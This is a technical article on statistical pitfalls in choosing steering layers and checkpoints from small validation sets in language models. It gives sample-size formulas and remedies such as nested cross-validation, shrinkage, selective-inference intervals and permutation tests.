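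They split the evaluation questions of each run at random into two halves, $S$ and $\bar S$. They found the checkpoint $c_S$ with the highest accuracy on $S$, then compared it with the final checkpoint $c_T$ on both halves. Writing $A_S(c)$ for the accuracy of checkpoint $c$ on half $S$, they define same-item optimism as

$$\left[A_S(c_S) - A_S(c_T)\right] - \left[A_{\bar S}(c_S) - A_{\bar S}(c_T)\right]$$

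The first bracket is the gain on the half of the questions used to choose the checkpoint, and the second is that checkpoint's gain on the other half. Chang and colleagues then swapped the halves and averaged over 200 random splits.

This matched-half measure rules out most other causes of a drop. Both brackets use the same checkpoint, and neither half is harder on average. Both figures also come from a single choice, so the measure avoids the extra regret that lowered the held-out results in the split tests by Ye and colleagues and by Wang.

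The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half. The gap between these gains, the same-item optimism, was 1.29 points (95 per cent interval 1.01 to 1.59), nearly the whole apparent gain. Each half had 250 to 2,000 questions, but the gain still almost vanished on the other half because the checkpoints differed so little in quality.

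In absolute terms, though, 1.29 points is less than independent candidates would produce. On GSM8K, the most common task, each half had about 660 questions. If accuracy were 0.7, a single score would have a standard error of 1.8 points, and the best score among 11 equally good, independent checkpoints would overstate that checkpoint's accuracy by about 2.8 points. The comparison is rough because the observed figure also covers other tasks. But checkpoints from one run probably answer most questions alike, which lowers the inflation, as similarity between layers does.

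In a separate analysis, Chang and colleagues found that using more validation questions to choose a checkpoint improved the choice slightly. In 60 runs on mathematical tasks, going from 32 questions to a little over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on independent test questions by 0.32 points (0.10 to 0.56). In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 raised it by 0.87 points.

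Even with all the validation questions, the chosen checkpoint was only 0.01 points better than the final one on the mathematical tasks, with an interval of −0.33 to 0.35. The search found nothing reliably better than defaulting to the final checkpoint. A layer sweep has no default as natural as that, but a layer that worked well in an earlier paper could serve as the default.

### Brain imaging and circular analysis

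Neuroscientists ran into this problem long before steering existed. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes called voxels. A researcher might find the voxels whose activity correlates most strongly with a personality score, then use the same scans to report the average correlation in those voxels. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, because the same data are used both to choose what to measure and to measure it. *The Failure of Blobology*, an opinion article, credits Ed Vul and others with noticing that correlations in brain-imaging studies, especially in social neuroscience, were suspiciously high.

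The inflation can be very large because studies often have few participants and always have many voxels. With 20 participants, a correlation must be at least 0.68 to be significant at p < 0.001. Every voxel that passes will show a correlation of 0.68 or more, even if its true correlation is 0.3 or zero. Among 10,000 voxels with no true correlation with the personality score, about ten would pass.

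A correlation found this way can still be real. If the researcher uses a threshold strict enough for the number of voxels, a voxel that passes probably has some connection to the score, and only the reported size is unreliable. Likewise, if the best effect in a sweep is larger than luck across all the layers would produce, the sweep can be good evidence that steering works at some layer, but it can still overstate how well steering works there.

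Recordings of brain activity over time are a closer parallel to layers, because neighbouring moments have similar signals. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who look for the period in which two conditions differ and then run their statistical test on that period alone. It cites an early study in which researchers openly chose their time windows after inspecting the differences. It says that researchers more often alternate between looking and testing for months until they lose track of which came first.

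### From rewritten instructions to layers

The gaps of 13 to 20 points that Hu and Tang found with 16 items overstate the inflation to expect from an ordinary layer sweep, because each came from a loop that used the same items for 20 rounds. The inflation averaged 7.6 points over the first three rounds and 13.6 over the second half of the run, so reusing the items added a good deal.

The first round is a better comparison because the selection set is still new. When the loop accepted a change in that round, the measured gain was too high by 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The normal model, with the spread of true effects taken from earlier runs, predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. Its predictions were less accurate in individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, for instance, it predicted 7.0 points and the gain was too high by 12.9, though that second figure comes from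 only four runs.

Even in the first round, the loop accepts its best candidate only if it beats the current instruction, which favours lucky scores. Most sweeps report their best layer regardless. Without the loop's condition, the model's predictions for the first round fall to 6.0, 2.2 and 0.7 points.

A layer sweep has more candidates, however, and going from 4 to 32 doubles $\kappa_K$ and therefore the predicted inflation, which would be about 12 points with 16 examples, 4 with 64 and 1.4 with 256. These figures assume that layers differ from one another as much as the rewritten instructions did, and that their errors are as independent as theirs were. Neighbouring layers probably have more similar errors, which would lower the inflation.

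The steering results are at least compatible with these estimates. Raj found almost no average drop using 68 to 300 validation questions, but an inflation of about a point would have been hard to detect. For Wang's model with 14 items, a drop of many points would be unsurprising, though the normalized patching score is a different measure and the other explanations for that drop remain possible.

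Steering researchers can also reuse the same 50 questions to choose the layer, the strength, the wording of the contrastive prompts and the method of building the vector. This can inflate the final score by more than the formula predicts for any single sweep, as happened with GEPA.

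## How many examples reliable site selection takes

The number of examples a sweep needs depends mainly on how much a steering vector's effect varies between examples and on how much better the best site is than the others. With no variation, one example would be enough to rank the layers, but real effects vary so much that the same vector pushes some answers in the wrong direction.

### How much the effect varies between examples

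Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40 per cent of each set to build the vector, 10 per cent for validation and 50 per cent for testing, so a typical set of 1,000 questions had about 100 for validation.

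For each question, they measured the logit difference between the two answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, is the change in logit difference per unit of strength. If the slope is negative, the example is anti-steerable, meaning the vector moves the model away from the intended behaviour.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some negative slopes. In many of the hard-to-steer datasets, almost half the examples were anti-steerable. Some of these datasets had two separate clusters of examples, and the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on one of them.

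Part of the variation came from whether the matching answer was labelled A or B. The vector worked better with A in some datasets and with B in others, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when building the vectors. Including equal numbers of each labelling in the validation set can keep this from adding noise to the average.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 datasets of the same kind with the same Llama model. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

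These shares give a rough estimate of the per-example variability $\sigma$. If the effects are normally distributed with mean $\mu$, the share of anti-steerable examples is $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A share of one third implies that $\sigma$ is about 2.3 times the average effect, and a share of 3 per cent implies that it is about half the average effect.

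Braun's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also gives average effects for the six datasets that were easiest to steer. Depending on the type of prompt used to build the vectors, these averages ranged from 2.12 to 3.15 logits, and the share of anti-steerable examples ranged from 9.5 to 22.5 per cent. If larger effects go with smaller shares, $\sigma$ is between 2.4 and 2.8 logits. This is a little too high for a single dataset because it includes differences between the six.

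The worked example with 32 sites assumed $\sigma = 1$ and an average effect of 0.3, which would make 38 per cent of examples anti-steerable. That is close to the one third that Braun and colleagues found, so the assumed noise wasn't unusually high.

Patching effects also vary across inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) intervened on one connection at a time in GPT-2 small and measured the effect on each input. The standard deviation was often about half the mean, in which case averaging over 25 inputs gives a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. Many researchers use faster, gradient-based approximations instead of running every intervention. For the approximation they tested, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the same precision would take more than 100 inputs.

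### Why the difference between two sites matters more

All of these figures describe variation at a single site. In a sweep, variation that the sites share doesn't affect the ranking, so what matters is how much the difference between two sites varies. Suppose the effects at both sites have standard deviation $\sigma$ and their correlation across examples is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the difference is then

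$$\sigma_D = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With $\sigma = 2.5$ logits, $\sigma_D$ is 3.5 logits at a correlation of zero and 1.1 at a correlation of 0.9.

Tan and colleagues' layer sweeps suggest that choosing a layer is easier than the large variation between examples would imply. Layer 13 worked best for many datasets in Llama, and layer 21 did in Qwen. They suspected that some datasets had seemed hard to steer only because they needed a different layer, so they repeated the sweep on the datasets that had steered worst. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, and as in Raj's sweeps, that much agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

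Comparing different vectors at the same layer may take more examples than comparing layers. Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt, for instance with and without an instruction to show the behaviour. The vectors had similar average effects but often worked on different questions. For some pairs of prompt types, the vectors' effects were negatively correlated across questions, which makes $\sigma_D$ larger than it would be for two unrelated sites.

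### Deriving the number of examples

Suppose one of $K$ sites is truly the best and another is worse by $\Delta$. On each example, take the best site's effect minus the other's. These differences have mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$, so their average over $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$. The worse site scores higher when this average is negative. If the average is roughly normal, the probability of that is

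$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma_D}\right)$$

There are up to $K-1$ worse sites, and any of them could get lucky. The probability that at least one does is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep the total below $\delta$, it is enough to keep each below $\delta/(K-1)$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_{1-\delta/(K-1)}\;\sigma_D}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

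where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

Take 32 sites, a 10 per cent risk of error and $\sigma_D = 0.5$. Each of the 31 comparisons may then fail with probability $0.1/31 \approx 0.0032$, for which $z$ is about 2.72. Ruling out sites that are worse by 0.1 takes $(2.72 \times 0.5/0.1)^2$, or about 185 examples. Ruling out sites that are worse by 0.05 takes about 740. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of sites:

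| Sites compared | Examples needed for a gap of 0.1 | Examples needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 | 335 |
| 32 | 185 | 740 |
| 110 | 245 | 970 |
| 640 | 325 | 1,300 |

Increasing the number of candidate sites from 4 to 640 requires about as many extra examples as halving the performance gap between sites. An experimenter can therefore save many examples by accepting a slightly worse layer, but few by dropping half the layers before the sweep.

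The correlation between sites' effects can matter as much as the gap between them. With $\sigma = 2.5$ logits, ruling out layers that are worse by half a logit takes about 370 examples if the layers' effects are uncorrelated, 185 if the correlation is 0.5, and 37 if it is 0.9.

For scores of 0 or 1, such as whether the answer matches the behaviour, $\sigma_D$ depends on how often two sites give different results. If they differ on a share $q$ of examples, the difference is 1 or −1 on those examples and 0 on the rest, so

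$$\sigma_D^2 = q - \Delta^2$$

Suppose two sites differ on 20 per cent of answers and one is better by 10 percentage points. The better site wins on 15 per cent of examples and loses on 5 per cent, so the variance of the difference is $0.20 - 0.01 = 0.19$. With 32 sites and a 10 per cent risk, the number of examples needed, $n$, is about 140. By the same calculation, 50 questions, the size of Panickssery and colleagues' validation sets, would be enough to rule out only layers at least 16 points worse.

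The formula overestimates how many examples are needed because it adds up the worse sites' chances of beating the best site as if only one could beat it at a time. When the best site gets an unlucky score, all its competitors become more likely to beat it. If the sites' individual errors are independent and all 31 competitors are worse by exactly 0.1, about 150 examples are enough, rather than the 185 the formula gives. Most real sweeps also include many sites that are much worse than the best and have little chance of winning, which lowers the number needed.

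### Naming the best site or finding a good one

With the number of examples the formula gives, the sweep will likely choose a site less than $\Delta$ worse than the best one. Finding the best site itself can take far more examples, because the runner-up may be almost as good.

In the worked example, the 32 true effects have a standard deviation of 0.2. The best site leads the second-best by about 0.08 on average, but by less than 0.01 in roughly one case in ten. With $\sigma_D = 0.5$, finding the better of two sites that differ by 0.01 would take more than 4,000 examples, even with no other candidates and a 10 per cent risk of error. This is usually unnecessary in practice, because choosing the second-best site would reduce the effect by only 0.01. It matters when the location is the finding, for example if a paper claims that a model represents refusal at layer 14 and not at layer 15.

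Searches for circuits (sets of connections that together carry out a task) have this problem with many connections at once. They score thousands of connections and keep those above a cut-off, and small changes in the data can move connections near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original examples and ran the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their connections. Méloux and colleagues note that some of this instability may come from a few borderline connections, but it could also mean that several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

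Changing the scoring method can sometimes make site selection more stable without more data. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each to search for a circuit. They compared the standard way of scoring connections with their own method, which follows each activation more closely as the input changes. The circuits found with their method reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. They also overlapped at least as much from sample to sample, and often more, so part of the instability came from the scoring method.

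An experimenter who only wants a good site on average needs fewer examples. Under the normal model, this number brings the expected regret down to a chosen value $r$:

$$n = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{2s^2\left[\left(1-\dfrac{r}{\kappa_K s}\right)^{-2}-1\right]}$$

Here $s$ is again the standard deviation of the true effects and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. With 32 sites, $s = 0.2$ and $\sigma_D = 0.5$, the average loss is 0.04 with 14 examples and 0.02 with 30.

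These numbers are much smaller than 185 because the requirement is weaker. Using 185 examples limits the risk of a loss of 0.1 or more even in the difficult case where every competing site is only 0.1 worse. With 14 examples, larger losses can still occur now and then, and the figure depends on the sites being spread out as the normal model assumes. For an exploratory sweep, where a poor choice does little harm, the average loss is probably the more useful target.

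### Measuring the chosen site's effect

A good choice of site doesn't make its validation score accurate, so measuring the effect takes held-out examples. For a 95 per cent interval that extends $w$ on either side of the estimate, the number of held-out examples is

$$m \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{w}\right)^2$$

The number of sites doesn't appear in the formula because the experimenter has already chosen the site. The formula uses $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma_D$ because the variation that cancels when two sites are compared remains when only one is measured. Measuring an effect can therefore take more examples than choosing the site. An interval of ±0.1 takes about 385 held-out examples when $\sigma = 1$, and an interval of ±0.5 logits takes about 100 when $\sigma = 2.5$ logits.

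For an accuracy near 0.5, $\sigma$ is 0.5, so an interval of ±10 percentage points requires about 100 questions and one of ±5 points requires about 385. To measure the gain in accuracy from steering, the experimenter can compare the steered and unsteered models on each question. If steering changes whether the answer matches on 30 per cent of questions and the gain is 20 points, the variance of the per-question difference is $0.30 - 0.04 = 0.26$, and an interval of ±10 points also requires about 100 questions.

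### When 10 to 20 examples are enough

With 32 sites and a 10 per cent risk, 10 examples are enough to rule out sites that are worse than the best by at least $0.86\,\sigma_D$, and 20 examples lower that threshold to $0.61\,\sigma_D$. These gaps are large, but they do occur in some sweeps.

Suppose a vector works at one layer and does nothing at the other 31. The difference between the working layer and any other is then the working layer's effect, so $\Delta = \mu$ and $\sigma_D = \sigma$. If the effect's mean and standard deviation are both 2.5 logits, about eight examples are enough to find the working layer. But if a third of examples are anti-steerable, as in Braun and colleagues' data as a whole, $\sigma$ is 2.3 times the mean effect and about 40 examples are needed.

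In this situation, 10 examples are enough if fewer than about 20 per cent of them are anti-steerable, and 20 are enough if fewer than about 27 per cent are. These figures are approximate because an average over 10 examples may be far from normally distributed if the examples form two clusters.

Ten or 20 examples are rarely enough to choose between neighbouring layers that both work. If the best layer is 0.2 logits ahead of its competitors, $\sigma$ is 2.5 and the correlation between layers is 0.95, the formula gives about 115 examples. Choosing one of the competitors instead would reduce an effect of 2.5 logits by less than a tenth, which many experimenters could reasonably accept.

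When each example is scored 0 or 1, the gap between two sites must be larger to be detectable. If the sites give different results on half the examples, 16 examples are enough to rule out a site only if it is at least about 40 percentage points worse. That might be enough to distinguish a layer where steering works from one where it produces nonsense, but not to choose between two layers that work moderately well.

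Sixteen examples can be enough to choose a site but are too few to measure its effect precisely. With $\sigma = 2.5$ logits, the 95 per cent interval from 16 held-out examples would be at least ±1.2 logits. An experimenter with few examples might therefore use 16 to choose the site and keep the rest for measuring the effect.

### Why repeated answers and paraphrases count for less

The formulas assume independent examples. Many steering experiments instead sample several answers to each prompt, because generating another answer is easier than writing another prompt. Extra answers average out the randomness of the generated text, but they don't show how steering works on other prompts.

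Suppose an experimenter samples $m$ answers to each of $P$ prompts. Write $\rho_c$ for the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. The answers are then worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Pm}{1+(m-1)\rho_c}$$

independent examples. With 20 prompts, 10 answers to each and $\rho_c = 0.5$, the 200 answers are worth about 36 examples. More answers hardly help, since the number can never exceed $P/\rho_c$, which is 40 here.

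Even a small $\rho_c$ matters when there are many answers per prompt. If only 5 per cent of the variance came from differences between prompts, McKenzie and colleagues' 4,914 responses to 38 prompts would give about as much precision as 660 independent responses. The standard error would be 2.7 times as large as if all the responses were independent.

When comparing two sites, $\rho_c$ should describe the difference between the sites' scores, not the scores themselves. A prompt's difficulty cancels out of this difference if it is the same at both sites. But if layer 13 always does better than layer 14 on a particular prompt, each extra answer to that prompt counts the same advantage again.

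Paraphrases of one prompt have the same problem, although new wording may add some information. Prompts written from one template can also be too alike, even if they mention different people or objects. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts from different templates, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups.

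In one case, an intervention meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones instead. Its circuit had come from a different prompt. So a thousand prompts from one template could precisely identify the best site for that template, but that site could still be a poor choice for another template.

Méloux and colleagues found that wording mattered less. When they paraphrased a dataset's prompts and repeated the search, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.80. The two results may be compatible, because Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits prompt by prompt, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit. Averaging could hide differences between individual prompts.

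The simplest solution is to average all the answers to a prompt, including answers to its paraphrases, and count the result as one example. If the site is meant to work for many templates, the experimenter also needs several templates in the validation set. With only three templates, the experimenter can't reliably estimate how much the best site varies from template to template, even with hundreds of prompts.

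### Estimating the variability from a pilot

The largest unknown in these formulas is usually $\sigma_D$. An experimenter can estimate it by running the candidate sites on 20 or 30 prompts and computing the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences between the leading site and each close competitor. The largest of these is the safest to use, since the difference varies more across prompts for some pairs of sites than for others.

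A pilot of 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate of the variance. If the differences are normal, the true variance could be about twice the estimate, which would double the required number of examples. Multiplying the number by 1.4 makes it large enough about 80 per cent of the time. If the pilot gives $\hat\sigma_D = 0.5$, the 32-site sweep with a gap of 0.1 would therefore need about 260 examples instead of 185.

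For scores of 0 or 1, the experimenter counts how often two sites give different results, and this estimate can be even less precise. If the sites differ on 4 of 20 prompts, the true share could be from about 6 to 44 per cent. At 44 per cent, a gap of 10 points would require about 320 examples, compared with 140 at 20 per cent.

The experimenter should set $\Delta$ to the smallest loss that would matter, for example a tenth of the effect they hope to achieve. The winner's lead in a small pilot is partly luck, so using it as $\Delta$ would make the main sweep too small.

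The experimenter can add the pilot prompts to the validation set, since they are used only to estimate variability and choose a site. They can't go in the held-out set, even if the site finally chosen was not the leading one in the pilot.

The pilot should also use the vectors planned for the main sweep. Braun found that vectors built from about 150 question pairs were nearly the same as those built from 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most datasets. That similarity somewhat overstates how stable the vectors are, because the 150 pairs came from the same 500. With fewer pairs, rebuilding the vectors could change which layer works best. Adding validation examples wouldn't fix this, because they only help identify the best layer for the vectors already built.

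## Ways to choose and report a site when examples are scarce

Forty examples are usually too few to choose a site reliably and also measure its effect precisely. Some remedies correct the reported effect, while others narrow the search. The calculations below use the same assumptions as the earlier example: 32 sites with independent errors, true effects that average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a per-example variability of 1.

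### Dividing 40 examples between choosing and measuring

The simplest remedy is to keep some examples as an untouched held-out set and run only the winner on them. The cost is that fewer examples remain for choosing. The normal model gives these averages:

| Examples for choosing | Examples for measuring | True effect of the chosen site | 95% interval for that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.52 | ±0.36 |
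| 20 | 20 | 0.58 | ±0.44 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.61 | ±0.62 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.62 | none |

An even split is a reasonable default. Using ten more examples to choose the site, and ten fewer to measure the effect, improves the effect by only 0.03 and makes the interval much wider. If the aim is to show that steering has any effect, choosing on 10 examples and measuring on 30 is slightly better, because the effect is then largest relative to its standard error.

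If the sites share some of their error, these figures understate how well you can choose between them. If they share half the error variance, as Hu and Tang's rewritten instructions did, choosing with 10 examples works as well as the table shows for 20.

### Choosing again on many splits

The estimate from a single split depends on which examples land in which half. Cross-validation uses every example both to choose a site and to test one, but never in the same round. The experimenter runs all 32 sites on all 40 examples and saves the scores. They divide the examples into five groups of eight, find the best site on four of the groups, and record that site's scores on the remaining group. They repeat this until each group has been held out once, then average the 40 recorded scores to get the estimate.

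Machine-learning researchers call the full version nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop makes every choice and an outer loop measures the result. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that the outer loop evaluates the selection procedure, not one final model. For steering, the estimate therefore measures how well a site chosen on 32 examples works, and the site may differ across the five rounds. The experimenter can still pick the final site using all 40 examples. In the worked example, the expected effect of that site is 0.62, against 0.61 for sites chosen on 32, so the estimate is only slightly too low.

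Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used ordinary cross-validation to tune classifiers on random data with no difference between the two classes, where no classifier can truly beat chance. The winning setting's cross-validation error was lower than its error on independent data, and nested cross-validation corrected this bias. The bias matters most in small samples. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) cites a bias often between 5 and 10 per cent in AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes) for data sets with fewer than 100 samples. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, found that studies using machine learning to identify autism reported higher accuracy when their samples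 were smaller.

The usual complaint about nested cross-validation is that it needs too much data and computation. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) calls it less efficient because it divides the data further, and often impractical for large problems. For a layer sweep, it takes little computation if the steering vectors come from other examples, since each round only looks up saved scores. If the vectors come from the same 40 examples, the experimenter has to rebuild them and rerun the sweep in every round.

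The loop must also include every choice that depended on the scores. An experimenter who tried three ways of building the vector and kept the best has to repeat that choice inside each round. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* considers this extension for studies that compare many classifiers, and warns that it takes a lot of computation and that the result is hard to interpret. Paraphrases of one prompt need to stay in the same group, or the outer loop will test the site on near-copies of the examples used to choose it.

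Cross-validation is unbiased over many experiments, but it can leave the score from a particular experiment inflated. If all five rounds choose the same site, the average of the recorded scores equals that site's score on all 40 examples, including any inflation from choosing the site on them. The correction comes from experiments in which the rounds choose different sites. When the rounds choose the same site, it's a good sign that the site leads by more than a few lucky examples, but it isn't proof, because any two rounds share three-quarters of the examples used to choose.

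The uncertainty is also hard to calculate. Berman and colleagues found that intervals from cross-fitting, a two-group version, were too narrow in small samples. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found that nested cross-validation gave better intervals than ordinary cross-validation, but in small samples the nested intervals varied a lot and were often wider than necessary. Wang's 200 random splits of 14 items showed that adding more splits doesn't solve this.

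Splitting the data can also help decide whether to accept a change. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) chose updates to a prediction model on two-thirds of the labelled data and judged them on the other third, in rotation. The rule accepted an update only if a cautious lower estimate of its gain exceeded a minimum, and then made the final choice again on all the data. When the same data were used to choose and judge updates, 12.5 to 25.6 per cent of the accepted ones brought no improvement on separate data, depending on the collection of tasks. With the new rule, at most 1.7 per cent brought no improvement. The lower estimate and the minimum gain probably account for part of that reduction. Sunaryono also had 1,800 labelled rows per task for choosing and judging updates.

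### Pulling the winner's score towards the average

A shrinkage estimator lets the experimenter choose and measure on all 40 examples and correct the score afterwards. Every score moves towards the average over all sites, $\bar\theta$:

$$\tilde\theta_j = \bar\theta + b\,(\hat\theta_j - \bar\theta), \qquad b = \frac{\hat s^2}{\hat s^2 + e^2}$$

This is the earlier formula for the expected true effect given the measured one, except that the experimenter now has to estimate the spread of true effects. Berman and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the error variance $e^2$ from the variance of the measured effects.

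Suppose the 32 measured effects have a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.065, and the largest is 0.83. With 40 examples, $e^2 = 1/40 = 0.025$, so $\hat s^2 = 0.040$ and $b = 0.040/0.065 \approx 0.62$. The corrected effect is $0.30 + 0.62 \times 0.53 \approx 0.63$. If sites share part of their error, $e^2$ should be the variance of only the part specific to each site.

The variance estimated from 32 scores is uncertain by about a quarter, which could put the corrected effect anywhere between 0.56 and 0.67. Correlation between layers makes the variance estimate less certain. If every site has the same standard error, the correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't reduce regret.

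Shrinkage fails badly when only one site has an effect, as can happen in patching maps. Suppose one site has a true effect of 0.8 and the other 31 have none. The true effects then have a variance of only 0.02, so $b$ is 0.44 and a perfectly accurate score of 0.80 shrinks to 0.37. A plot of all the scores will usually show this pattern. If one site scores far above the rest, its uncorrected score is the better estimate.

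Berman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in simulations of two options with 20 to 100 observations in total. To remove bias in the winner's estimate, they recommend cross-fitting when the options are equal or differ by up to half the standard deviation of a single observation. They recommend no correction when the gap is 0.8 standard deviations, which is four standard errors with 100 observations. The gap between two steering sites can reach four standard errors with fewer examples, because the experimenter compares the sites on the same prompts.

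Removing the bias adds noise, and when Berman and colleagues judged the methods by average squared error instead, shrinkage or no correction often did best. Choosing the option with the highest score on all the data had the lowest regret throughout.

### Intervals for a site that won a search

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that an ordinary 95 per cent interval is too optimistic for the site that scored best. If 32 sites are equally good and their errors are independent, the interval contains the selected site's true effect only about 44 per cent of the time ($0.975^{32}$).

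One fix is to widen the interval so that the 95% confidence level applies to all 32 sites at once, which takes 3.16 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. For the winning site, whose estimated effect is 0.83, the interval becomes 0.33 to 1.33.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024) offers a sharper method, which Berman and colleagues describe. The chosen site must have outscored the runner-up, so its score follows a normal distribution truncated below the runner-up's score. The method finds the true effects that would make the observed score unsurprising under that distribution.

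The corrected estimate for the winner depends heavily on the runner-up's score. If the runner-up scored 0.70, the estimate is about 0.76, with an interval from 0.09 to 1.13. If it scored 0.80, the estimate falls to 0.28 and the lower limit to about −2.3, which is too low to be useful. This will happen often because the top scores in layer sweeps are commonly close.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey therefore propose a hybrid that keeps the interval within a very cautious one covering all the sites. Here the lower limit couldn't fall below about 0.23. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid guarantees its coverage only over all experiments together, not separately for each site that might win. Berman and colleagues found its intervals wider than necessary. The numbers above also hold only if the errors are independent. For real layers, we would have to estimate how all 32 scores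 vary together, and 40 examples are too few to do that well.

### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

To find out only whether steering works at any of the sites, researchers can run a permutation test, which repeats the search on data where steering can have no consistent effect.

Take questions with two possible answers, and measure how much steering raises the logit of the matching answer relative to the other. For a random half of the questions, swap which answer counts as matching. This reverses the sign of those questions' effects at every site. Then average the effects again, find the best site, and write down its score. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is

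$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled maxima at least as large as the real one}}{1 + 1000}$$

In the worked example, the shuffled maxima would average about 0.35 and only 5 per cent would exceed 0.5, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for the winning site's 0.83. Each shuffle swaps the same questions at every site, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the experimenter doesn't need to guess how many independent candidates the sweep contained. The test also requires no further model runs.

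The test can't produce a very low p-value from a very small sample. If the experimenter decides separately for each question whether to swap, five questions allow only 32 patterns, so the p-value can't be much lower than 0.03.

A low p-value doesn't show that 0.83 is an accurate estimate or that the winning layer is better than its neighbours. The experimenter can estimate how high the best score would be by luck alone by adapting Giummarra and colleagues' simulation of useless prompt revisions.

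A more demanding test shuffles the labels on the pairs used to build the vector, rebuilds the vector at every layer and reruns the sweep. This shows whether the behaviour's own direction matters, or whether any vector of that size would have changed the answers. The shuffled vectors have to be rescaled, because differences with random signs partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The test takes a lot of compute, since a sweep of 110 configurations on 50 questions takes 5,500 model runs and 100 shuffles take 550,000.

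### Ranking layers before steering

Comparing fewer layers makes it less likely that one scores best by chance, but the experimenter needs a way to rule out the others without using the validation examples. Hundia and colleagues rank layers by the discriminability index $d'$, which measures how well the vector's training activations separate. Braun and colleagues had earlier used $d'$ to predict which behaviours a vector can steer.

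For each training activation $a$ at a layer, compute its position along the steering vector $v$:

$$x_a = \frac{2\,(a - \mu)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the average activation with the behaviour and the average without it. The two averages lie at $+1$ and $-1$. The index divides the distance between them by the typical spread within each group:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(x^+) - \text{mean}(x^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(x^+) + \text{var}(x^-)\right)}}$$

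The numerator is always 2, so a layer with a spread of 0.65 has a $d'$ of about 3.1. Building the vector already produced the activations, so the ranking requires no extra model runs.

The sweep described earlier covers 22 layers and five strengths, for a total of 110 configurations. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ leaves 5 configurations, and trying the top three layers leaves 15. With 50 validation questions and accuracies near 0.5, the upper reference for inflation falls from 0.18 for the full sweep to 0.12 for 15 configurations and 0.08 for 5.

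Hundia and colleagues measured the cost as the share of the full sweep's improvement that the shortcut recovered on test questions. They repeated the experiment with free-form answers, using 128 training pairs and 32 prompts each for validation and testing, and with vectors built from three different positions:

| Setting | Top layer by $d'$ (median) | Best of the top three (median) |
|---|---|---|
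| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free-form, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Free-form, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free-form, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The medians don't show how badly the shortcut did in some cases. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.86 without steering, 0.82 at both the top layer and the best of the top three, and 0.88 with the full sweep. The shortcut was therefore worse than not steering, though only by a few questions. For hallucination in the same model, accuracy rose from 0.36 without steering to 0.48 at the top layer, 0.66 at the best of three, and 0.80 with the full sweep. In Gemma-2-9B, the best of three reached 0.76 and the full sweep 0.96. Hallucination had a high $d'$ in all three models, so good separation at a layer doesn't guarantee that steering there works best.

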